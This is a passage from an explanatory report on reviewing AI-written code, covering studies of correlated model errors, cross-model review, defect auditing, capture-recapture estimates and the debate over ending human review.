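*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewing model with no description of what the code is for can only check the code against itself. The paper adds that if the reviewing model comes from the same family as the model that wrote the code, the two share training data and blind spots, so the chance that both miss a defect approaches the chance that either one alone would miss it. In practice, most review tools also receive a description of the change, and often the ticket that requested it, so they can compare the code with its stated purpose. This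 helps unless the author has misread or misdescribed the task.

There is good evidence that models' mistakes overlap in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and vote on the answers. Voting improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent, and no combination of models beat the best single one. These studies measured question answering and code writing, but similar overlap in code review would not be surprising.

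A model can still correct some of its own mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's without running them, and returned a final version of each.

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
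|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own faulty programs, so a reviewer can be useful even when it shares the author's training. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better on the same programs. But when Opus 4.7 was the author, switching to a different reviewer repaired no more programs and broke ten more. The strength of the reviewer seems to matter at least as much as whether it differs from the author. Both reviewers also had difficulty with the stronger author's faults, although ten faulty programs are too few to say more. The table also includes programs that the reviewers broke by rewriting the code, which an ordinary comment wouldn't have done.

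In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models looked for 150 errors planted in 30 documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. A third of the documents were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer and not from mixing models. The experiment also can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, because the errors were planted.

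CRBugBench reports the largest test of mixing models on code review. Yang and colleagues ran three separate reviews of each change and had another agent combine them.

| Reviewer | Bugs people caught before merge | Bugs people found after merge | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one review | 65.6% | 49.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three reviews combined | 68.0% | 53.6% | 39.2% |
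| Three different models, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% | 40.2% |

Mixing reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than repeating GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither helped much. If three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol had missed bugs independently, only about 8% of the bugs would have escaped all three. The combined reviews missed more than that, perhaps partly because the combining agent discarded correct findings, so the result doesn't prove that all three models missed the same bugs. But it fits the rule that repeating one method brings diminishing returns. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the Django fixes a second time at high effort and reached the same verdict on every one.

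On the same benchmark, adding the bugs that people had caught lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's miss rate from 42.7% to 25.5%, while two additional reviews by the model lowered it only to 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the benchmark guarantees that they catch half of the bugs and nobody discarded any of their findings. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a person's misses overlap with an agent's much less than another model's do.

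Mixing models may work better elsewhere. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But it notes that every model in such a group judges the code against a specification it did not write and cannot question. If the shop's ticket specifies three attempts and omits the overnight job that already retries failed emails, ten different models could agree that the change matches the ticket exactly.

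### What turns up after the merge

Studies of merged code show what escaped the whole pipeline. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 4,505 merged AI-written changes for 30 days. Of these, 22.9% had a later bug fix that touched at least one of the same files, but most of those fixes dealt with something else. After people and a language model ruled out the unrelated fixes, 4.5% of the changes remained, as mentioned in the previous section.

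The researchers compared AI and human authors over a shorter period for which they had data on both. In that period, 3.68% of AI-written changes and 2.34% of human-written ones needed a verified repair. The odds ratio of 1.62 given earlier has a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39, so the difference is probably real but could be small. Half of the repairs came within a week. Both rates are best read as minimums because they leave out defects that took more than a month to fix or were never fixed.

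Code-checking tools find a different mix of problems. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, about 16% of the merged AI-written bug fixes introduced at least one new issue, according to the code-checking tool SonarQube. Of the 1,190 issues, 89% concerned maintainability, such as repeated text or functions that are hard to follow. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of those in its most serious category. Nearly half of the bugs were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which normally makes a program fail when it reaches that line.

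An automated reviewer or a simple test should have caught such mistakes. Some may be false alarms, and others may be in code that rarely runs. The study has no human-written fixes for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI agents introduce more of these problems than people do.

AI authors do better on other measures. *Not All Agents Are Equal* searched the added lines for patterns that often signal a security problem, such as a password written into the code. It found at least one in 2.9% of AI-written changes and 4.6% of human-written ones. The ranking of individual agents also depends on the measure. OpenAI's Codex had the highest share of changes needing a verified repair, at 5.5% compared with 3.7% for Devin, but its revert rate was lower, at 6.1% compared with 14.5%. One reason may be that the revert count includes any commit that looked like a revert and touched the change's most heavily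 edited file, so some may have undone a different change.

None of these studies isolates defects that both reviewers missed, because many of the changes may have had little or no review. The counts in Duma and colleagues' analysis, which draws on the same public dataset, imply that about 61% of the AI-written changes had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had some visible human involvement. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a record, and these shares include changes that projects never merged. Even so, a wrong number of arguments in merged code may reflect how often changes have only one reviewer or none, more than what two reviewers overlook.

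## Ways to measure and reduce what gets past both

The 17.9% joint miss rate on CRBugBench applies to one agent and a set of open-source bugs that somebody eventually found. To measure the rate in its own code, a team has to search for unreported defects, or plant defects and see who finds them.

### Auditing machine-cleared changes

A team can pick machine-cleared changes at random and have people review them again, more carefully than usual. The choice has to be random, because auditors who pick changes that look suspicious learn little about the rest.

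A team that audits a sample of 300 cleared changes and finds no defects can be 95% confident only that the defect rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would still be entirely clean about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After n clean audits, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits. In a system the size of Meta's RADAR, which had merged 331,720 changes, a 1% rate would mean about 3,300 defective changes.

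This limit also assumes the auditors catch every defect. If they catch half, as developers did with the planted issues in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the true rate could be 2%. If they catch 20%, the median in Cate's audit, it could be 5%. Auditors therefore need more time than ordinary reviewers, and they should open related files and run the code. It would also make sense to hide the automated reviewer's verdict from them and mix in some changes it criticised, so they don't start out expecting to find nothing.

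Auditors may disagree about what they see, too. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for review agents, three expert developers labelled the same 60 AI-written reviews. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. Having two auditors read each change helps with this. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), a statistics paper about inspectors who overlook things, recording which defects both inspectors found should also make the estimated rate more precise.

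Working backwards from bugs the team has already fixed takes less work. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build their own version of CRBugBench from their project history, which would show how often the automated reviewer misses bugs that people let through. But the team needs a long history, because only 865 of the 8,639 review threads that the researchers sampled yielded a usable bug. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which an organisation checks how much review each known defect had received from people and from programs. They note that the results arrive late, because somebody has to discover the defect first.

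### Planting defects

A team can fill in all four boxes of the table directly by planting known defects in changes and letting both reviewers work as usual. It needs a reliable way to stop those changes from merging and a fair number of planted defects. If 11 of 60 planted defects get past both reviewers, the joint miss rate is 18%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 30%.

The main difficulty in testing reviewers with planted bugs is making the bugs hard enough to find. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), automated reviewers accepted only 1.0% of programs with planted bugs when asked for just a verdict, and 0.8% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. The best agent on CRBugBench missed 28.1% of real bugs. The two tests differ in many ways, but a team that planted bugs like those in the first test could easily conclude that its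 automated reviewer misses almost nothing.

Putting back real defects that the team once fixed should give more realistic results. Researchers did something similar with requirements documents long before AI reviewers existed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments by Briand and colleagues in which each document contained 15 to 29 such defects. With AI reviewers, the team also has to remove the later project history, or an agent could look up the fix.

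The results of planting bugs depend on who reviews the code and how. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's paper on CriticGPT, reports that language models caught many more planted bugs than the company's contractors did. It attributes most of the gap to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by their limited knowledge of the subject and the difficulty of the task. A team that wants to measure its own reviewers should therefore plant bugs in their normal work rather than in a special exercise.

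Reviewers who know that some changes contain planted defects will probably look harder, so the measurement will overstate how many defects they normally catch. Planting defects might also improve review itself, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and planting makes defects less rare. None of the code review studies described here tested this.

### Estimating what is left from two reviews

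Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching some more. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and according to Takamatsu and colleagues, researchers have used it to estimate the defects left after software inspections since 1992. If one reviewer finds n₁ defects, another finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

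N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If a colleague finds 12 defects in a month's changes, an agent finds 15, and 9 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20. Together they found 18, so about two defects got past both. When the numbers are this small, statisticians usually add 1 to each of the three counts and subtract 1 from the result, which here gives 19.8.

The formula can be tested on CRBugBench, where the total number of bugs is known. Out of every 100 bugs, people caught 50, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9, and 39.8 were caught by both. The formula gives 50 × 71.9 ÷ 39.8 = 90.3 bugs in total. People and the agent found 82.1 between them, so the formula predicts that they missed 8.2. They actually missed 17.9, more than twice as many.

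The formula fails because the reviewers tend to miss the same bugs. It assumes that people caught the same share of all bugs as they did of the agent's bugs. They caught 55% of the agent's bugs but only 50% of all bugs, because the agent's list contains too many bugs that are easy for everyone to catch. The earlier calculation, which assumed independent misses, gave 14.05 rather than 8.2 because it used the true total of 100. Capture-recapture has to estimate the total from two lists that both contain too few hard bugs.

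Sorting the defects by difficulty first can remove much of this error. In the invented example from the previous section, each reviewer misses 10% of the easy defects and 70% of the hard ones.

| | True number | Each reviewer finds | Both find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy defects | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 50 |
| Hard defects | 50 | 15 | 4.5 | 50 |
| All defects in one calculation | 100 | 60 | 45 | 80 |

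Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives exactly 100. In practice, a team could separate defects visible in the diff from the rest. Some of the error would remain, because visibility in the diff is only part of what makes a defect hard to find.

False alarms push the estimate up because they lengthen one reviewer's list but never appear on the other. If 16% of Opus 5's findings were false and the team counted them all, the estimate of what both missed would rise from 8.2 to 11.7, which is closer to the truth only by luck. Takamatsu and colleagues saw the same effect when they counted how often parts of a huge machine-written proof refer to one another. With a search tool whose matches were right 81.8% of the time, the formula gave 1.22 times the true number.

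Reviewers who look for different things also make the estimate too high. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four commercial review tools on 146 changes. The tools flagged 617 locations, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. With so little overlap, the formula would give an enormous estimate of undiscovered defects. It is more likely that the tools looked for different kinds of problem and that some of their findings were false or trivial.

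The worst mistake would be to use an ordinary shared review, in which the person sees the agent's comments first. If that person keeps all of the agent's findings, m equals the agent's whole list, and the formula gives zero remaining defects, however many both missed. The two reviews therefore have to be separate. Even then, if the findings are confirmed and both reviewers were looking for the same kinds of defect, the result is best read as a minimum.

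### Changing how people review

Most remedies on the human side are only proposals. Meta ran a randomised trial of extra reviewers on its riskiest changes, but measured risk scores rather than defects.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the change before seeing any machine comments, but this remains a proposal. On CRBugBench, people and Opus 5 working separately caught a combined 82.1% of the bugs. If people had only checked Opus 5's list, the total would have stayed at 71.9%. A review tool could enforce the order by hiding the automated comments until the person submits a first set of notes, although a busy reviewer could submit an empty one. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes the opposite order. The AI and the code's author go back and forth until the AI has no more suggestions, and then a designated colleague decides whether anyone else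 needs to look. This saves people time, but anyone who does review the change sees it only after the AI has cleared it.

Splitting large changes is also an untested remedy. Yang and colleagues recommend it because agents catch fewer bugs in larger changes, and Osmani suggests telling coding agents to produce small ones. There is evidence that small changes are easier to review, but not that splitting a large one helps. If the shop's developer had changed both `invoices.py` and `mail.py`, splitting the work by file would have hidden the clash between them from anyone who read only one half. Separating unrelated edits, such as a renaming and a new condition, is much less likely to hide such a clash.

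Yang and colleagues would also leave maintainability and the project's long-term values to people, again as an untested recommendation. It seems sensible to go further and ask people about whatever isn't written down. A reviewer of the invoice change could be required to explain what `mail.send` does when it fails and whether the mail company has asked for anything. The first requires opening the other file. The danger is that reviewers will stop reading the code because their job is now to think about larger matters.

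Some researchers want to show people where to look instead. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, designed with 17 practitioners, for reviewing AI-written changes that touch several files. The reviewer moves from an overview to single files and then to passages of code, with a risk rating for each file and line. The team surveyed opinions of the tool but did not test its effect on defects. After watching an animation of it, 63% of 43 respondents expected it to reduce their effort. About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, which probably made them more favourable. The experiments with mammograms also suggest that people who see some areas marked may search the others less.

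Yu and colleagues, who found that people approve AI-written changes more readily with experience, propose three untested ways to counter this habituation. The first is to rotate reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's changes. This conflicts with evidence from Microsoft that reviewers' comments become much more useful once they know a file, so a team would do better to rotate among people who already know the code.

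Their second proposal is to have a second person re-examine changes from long runs of approvals. A run by itself is weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful reviewer who rightly approves 90% of changes will approve the next 20 in a row about 12% of the time. Defects that the second person finds in those changes are stronger evidence. Their third proposal is a chart that shows reviewers their own approval rate next to the defects found later.

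Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people instead of code. An auditor picks a piece of work, studies it, and then questions the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes, as in an oral exam. Those being questioned may use AI tools to find and display the work but not to produce answers, and they get too little notice to learn it all beforehand. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain it. If nobody can, the organisation pauses any release that depends on the work until someone can.

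The arithmetic is the same as for auditing changes. If the people responsible would fail on a quarter of all work, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues designed the procedure for companies developing advanced AI, where one audit might cover hundreds of changes, and no organisation has published results from it. It would catch some defects only indirectly. For example, someone who had to explain how the shop's new loop behaves when the mail service is down might well discover that it doesn't retry. The prospect of an audit could also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1990s experiments in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

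### What a million reviews show about working with agents

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people and agents share reviews. It covers 1.02 million changes in 207 open-source projects from May 2022 to February 2026. The study divides each project's history into a period before AI review, one with simpler language-model reviewers, and one with agents. It also records the order in which people and programs commented on each change.

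Review became faster in most projects. The table gives the days from submission to decision per thousand lines of code.

| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Before AI review | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Quickly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Quickly, with the earlier language models | 22% | 5.4 | 5.3 |

In the first two groups, reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were faster than reviews by people alone. Reviews that a person started and an agent joined later were not. Dividing review time by the number of lines somewhat overstates the agents' speed, because they tended to review larger changes in these two groups. But reviews were also 16–48% less likely to last more than two days under the faster patterns, so at least part of the gain is probably real.

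In 75–95% of these faster reviews, the agent posted a summary of the change and a person then replied with one short comment. In one, the person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. This pattern could be an efficient division of labour or the reduced checking described in the section on automated verdicts. Zhong and colleagues didn't count defects, so they can't tell which.

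Instead, the study measured quality by looking for "review smells", which are warning signs in the process such as a very large change or a missing description. With agents in use, 71–75% of human-only reviews had at least one smell, compared with 78–86% for most types of review involving an AI agent. The difference comes mainly from one smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. An automated reviewer that a project runs on every change meets this definition automatically. This smell is a fair warning about relying on one tool that has blind spots, but the higher rate doesn't show that more defects got through.

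### Getting more from the automated reviewer

Researchers have tested remedies for automated reviewers much more thoroughly than for human ones, since they can run an agent on the same thousand changes repeatedly. Yang and colleagues tried a different prompt, several agents at once, and more computing time for a single agent. The usual prompt told agents to report only important problems. The new one asked for a comprehensive list, ranked by severity, so that agents wouldn't discard a real bug too early.

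| Model and method | Recall in top five, before | After | Cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, comprehensive prompt | 58.3% | 64.1% | 1.10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, comprehensive prompt | 57.3% | 62.7% | 0.90 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second agent improves the review | 57.3% | 59.6% | 2.05 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, five reviews combined | 57.3% | 62.0% | 5.55 times |
| Claude Opus 5, comprehensive prompt | 71.9% | 71.2% | 1.07 times |
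| GPT-5.6 Luna, lowest to highest effort | about 36% | about 57% | 23.22 times |

The prompt's best result was a gain of 5.8 percentage points at 1.10 times the cost. The best multi-agent method gained 4.7 points at 5.55 times the cost, but on a different model. The contrast is sharper on GPT-5.6 Sol alone, where the new prompt gained more than combining five reviews did and made each review slightly cheaper.

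An automated reviewer lowers the joint miss rate only by catching bugs that people missed. The new prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall on those bugs from 49.0% to 54.0%, which lowers the joint miss rate from 25.5% to 23.0%. Combining five reviews lowers it to 23.2%. Both improvements are small compared with switching to Opus 5, which lowers it to 17.9%.

The prompt didn't help Opus 5, which already listed many findings. Its reviews grew from about six findings to ten, and its recall within the top five findings fell slightly. Yang and colleagues think newer models learn in training to do what the prompt asks, and they advise teams to retest such settings whenever they change models. The benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, so some of the gains on the older models may have come with more mistaken comments.

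Raising the effort level helped the small Luna model a great deal, but most of the gain came before the highest level. The model already caught about 56% of the bugs at the second-highest level, so a team has little reason to pay for the highest.

Asking an agent to reconsider its own review may help weaker models more. In *CR-Bench-v2*, this step improved detection for every model tested, in every category with enough defects to judge. The largest gain was on compatibility defects, where GPT-5.2's detection rate rose from 12.8% to 43.6%. GPT-5.2 is an older model, and the similar method in the table improved GPT-5.6 Sol's result by only about two points.

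*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* found that requesting explanations and proposed fixes barely changed how many planted bugs the reviewers caught. They are still worth requesting because a person can check them, for example by running the tests on a proposed fix.

### The case for ending human review

If agents keep improving and the remedies for human review remain unproven, a team might reasonably ask why it should keep human reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that teams should drop human review for most changes. Human review takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations and often delays a change by more than a day. Reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, which programs can handle, and they are unreliable at finding deep logical errors.

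Monperrus considers it a dead end to have AI write the code and people review it. The code looks right and passes its tests, careful checking is exhausting, and the queue keeps growing, so people approve changes without really reading them. The team then waits for a human review that only looks like a safeguard. It would be more honest to have an independent agent review the change and to call in a person only when the agent's confidence is low or the risk is high.

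The best evidence for this position appeared after the paper. Monperrus predicts that the set of defects only people catch will shrink as agents improve, while the cost of human review stays the same. On CRBugBench, 20 of every 100 known bugs were caught only by people when the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With Opus 5, released in July, the figure was 10. If it halves again, many human reviews that are worth their cost today will no longer be worth it.

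The software company that He and colleagues studied has already moved some way in this direction without a sudden drop in quality, although a smaller drop could have gone unnoticed in their data.

The most direct reply is that ten bugs in every hundred is still a lot, and agents do worse on large company codebases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports removing human reviewers only for narrow, low-stakes changes. Monperrus suggests running several agents and requiring them all to agree, but combining five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol still left 38% of known bugs undetected. Much of Monperrus's other evidence concerns how well agents write and repair code, which is a related but different skill from reviewing it.

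Monperrus would still reserve human judgement for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last category may be much larger than it looks. Nobody wrote down the mail company's phone request for a minute's wait between attempts, so the shop's invoice change belongs in this category, but only the colleague who took the call could know that. An agent can't ask for help with a requirement it has never heard of. To send such changes to a person, the shop would have to either write these requests down or keep showing changes to people who might remember them.

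### What people disagree about

The other main reply is that review spreads knowledge. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* argued in 2025 that full automation overlooks shared ownership of the code and awareness of what colleagues are doing. Monperrus answers that agents can explain a change to anyone who asks, more fully than a busy colleague would, but he accepts that teams may need pair programming and mentoring to replace the informal conversations.

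People may learn less from asking for an explanation than from working something out themselves. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. But approving a change without reading it teaches nothing, so if Monperrus is right about how people review AI-written code, a team that ends human review may lose less learning than it thinks.

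In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' articles and Reddit threads and used language models to label a random sample of 3,100. From these they built a diagram of 67 cause-and-effect relationships, and they settled on one direction for 64 of them. In the diagram, for example, more review work leads to shallower reading. People then understand less of the code, which makes their next review worse.

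Of the three contested relationships, the two that matter most here are whether automated review makes code better and whether it makes code more secure. Some practitioners report that it catches real defects across files, while others report that it misses serious ones and creates false confidence. The third relationship is whether review rules slow a team down. This seems to depend on the rules, since requiring a person to review every change adds delay, while requiring human review only for risky changes can reduce it.

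The other 64 could still be false, even though the sources agree on them. The sources include vendors and enthusiastic early adopters, and AI may have written some of the articles. Agarwal and colleagues present the diagram as a set of claims for others to test.

They also show that the matter is hard to settle with public records. In their analysis of GitHub projects, the share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. Yu and colleagues, however, reported declining scrutiny, and Duma and colleagues found that most AI-written changes had no review at all. The studies cover different projects and periods, and their definitions differ. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, AI-written changes have more or less independent review than human-written ones depending on whether the developer who instructed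 the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

### What evidence would decide it

The question about defects is easier to answer. A company that lets an agent approve changes could send a random sample of them to its ordinary reviewers, under ordinary time pressure, before merging. The harmful defects those reviewers find are the ones that would escape if human review ended. A second, slower audit of the same changes would show what both the agent and the reviewers had missed. If the reviewers find almost nothing and the auditors find many defects, Monperrus is right that routine human review provides little protection, but ending it won't stop the defects the auditors found from getting through.

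Waiting for production incidents would take far longer. Suppose one in 590 machine-cleared changes would cause an incident, and human review would prevent 36% of those, the share of Opus 5's misses that people caught. A randomised trial would need about 58,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta has enough changes for this, but few other companies do, and even Meta would struggle if the incident rate were as low as RADAR's appears to be.

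Finding out whether people lose their understanding of the code requires a longer experiment. A company could let agents alone approve routine changes in randomly chosen parts of its software and keep human review in the rest. After a year, it could question the people responsible for each part about how it works, as in a comprehension audit, and compare how long they take to repair failures and how many defects they catch in the risky changes they still review. It could also add pair programming in some of the parts where agents approve routine changes, to see whether that replaces what people used to learn from review.
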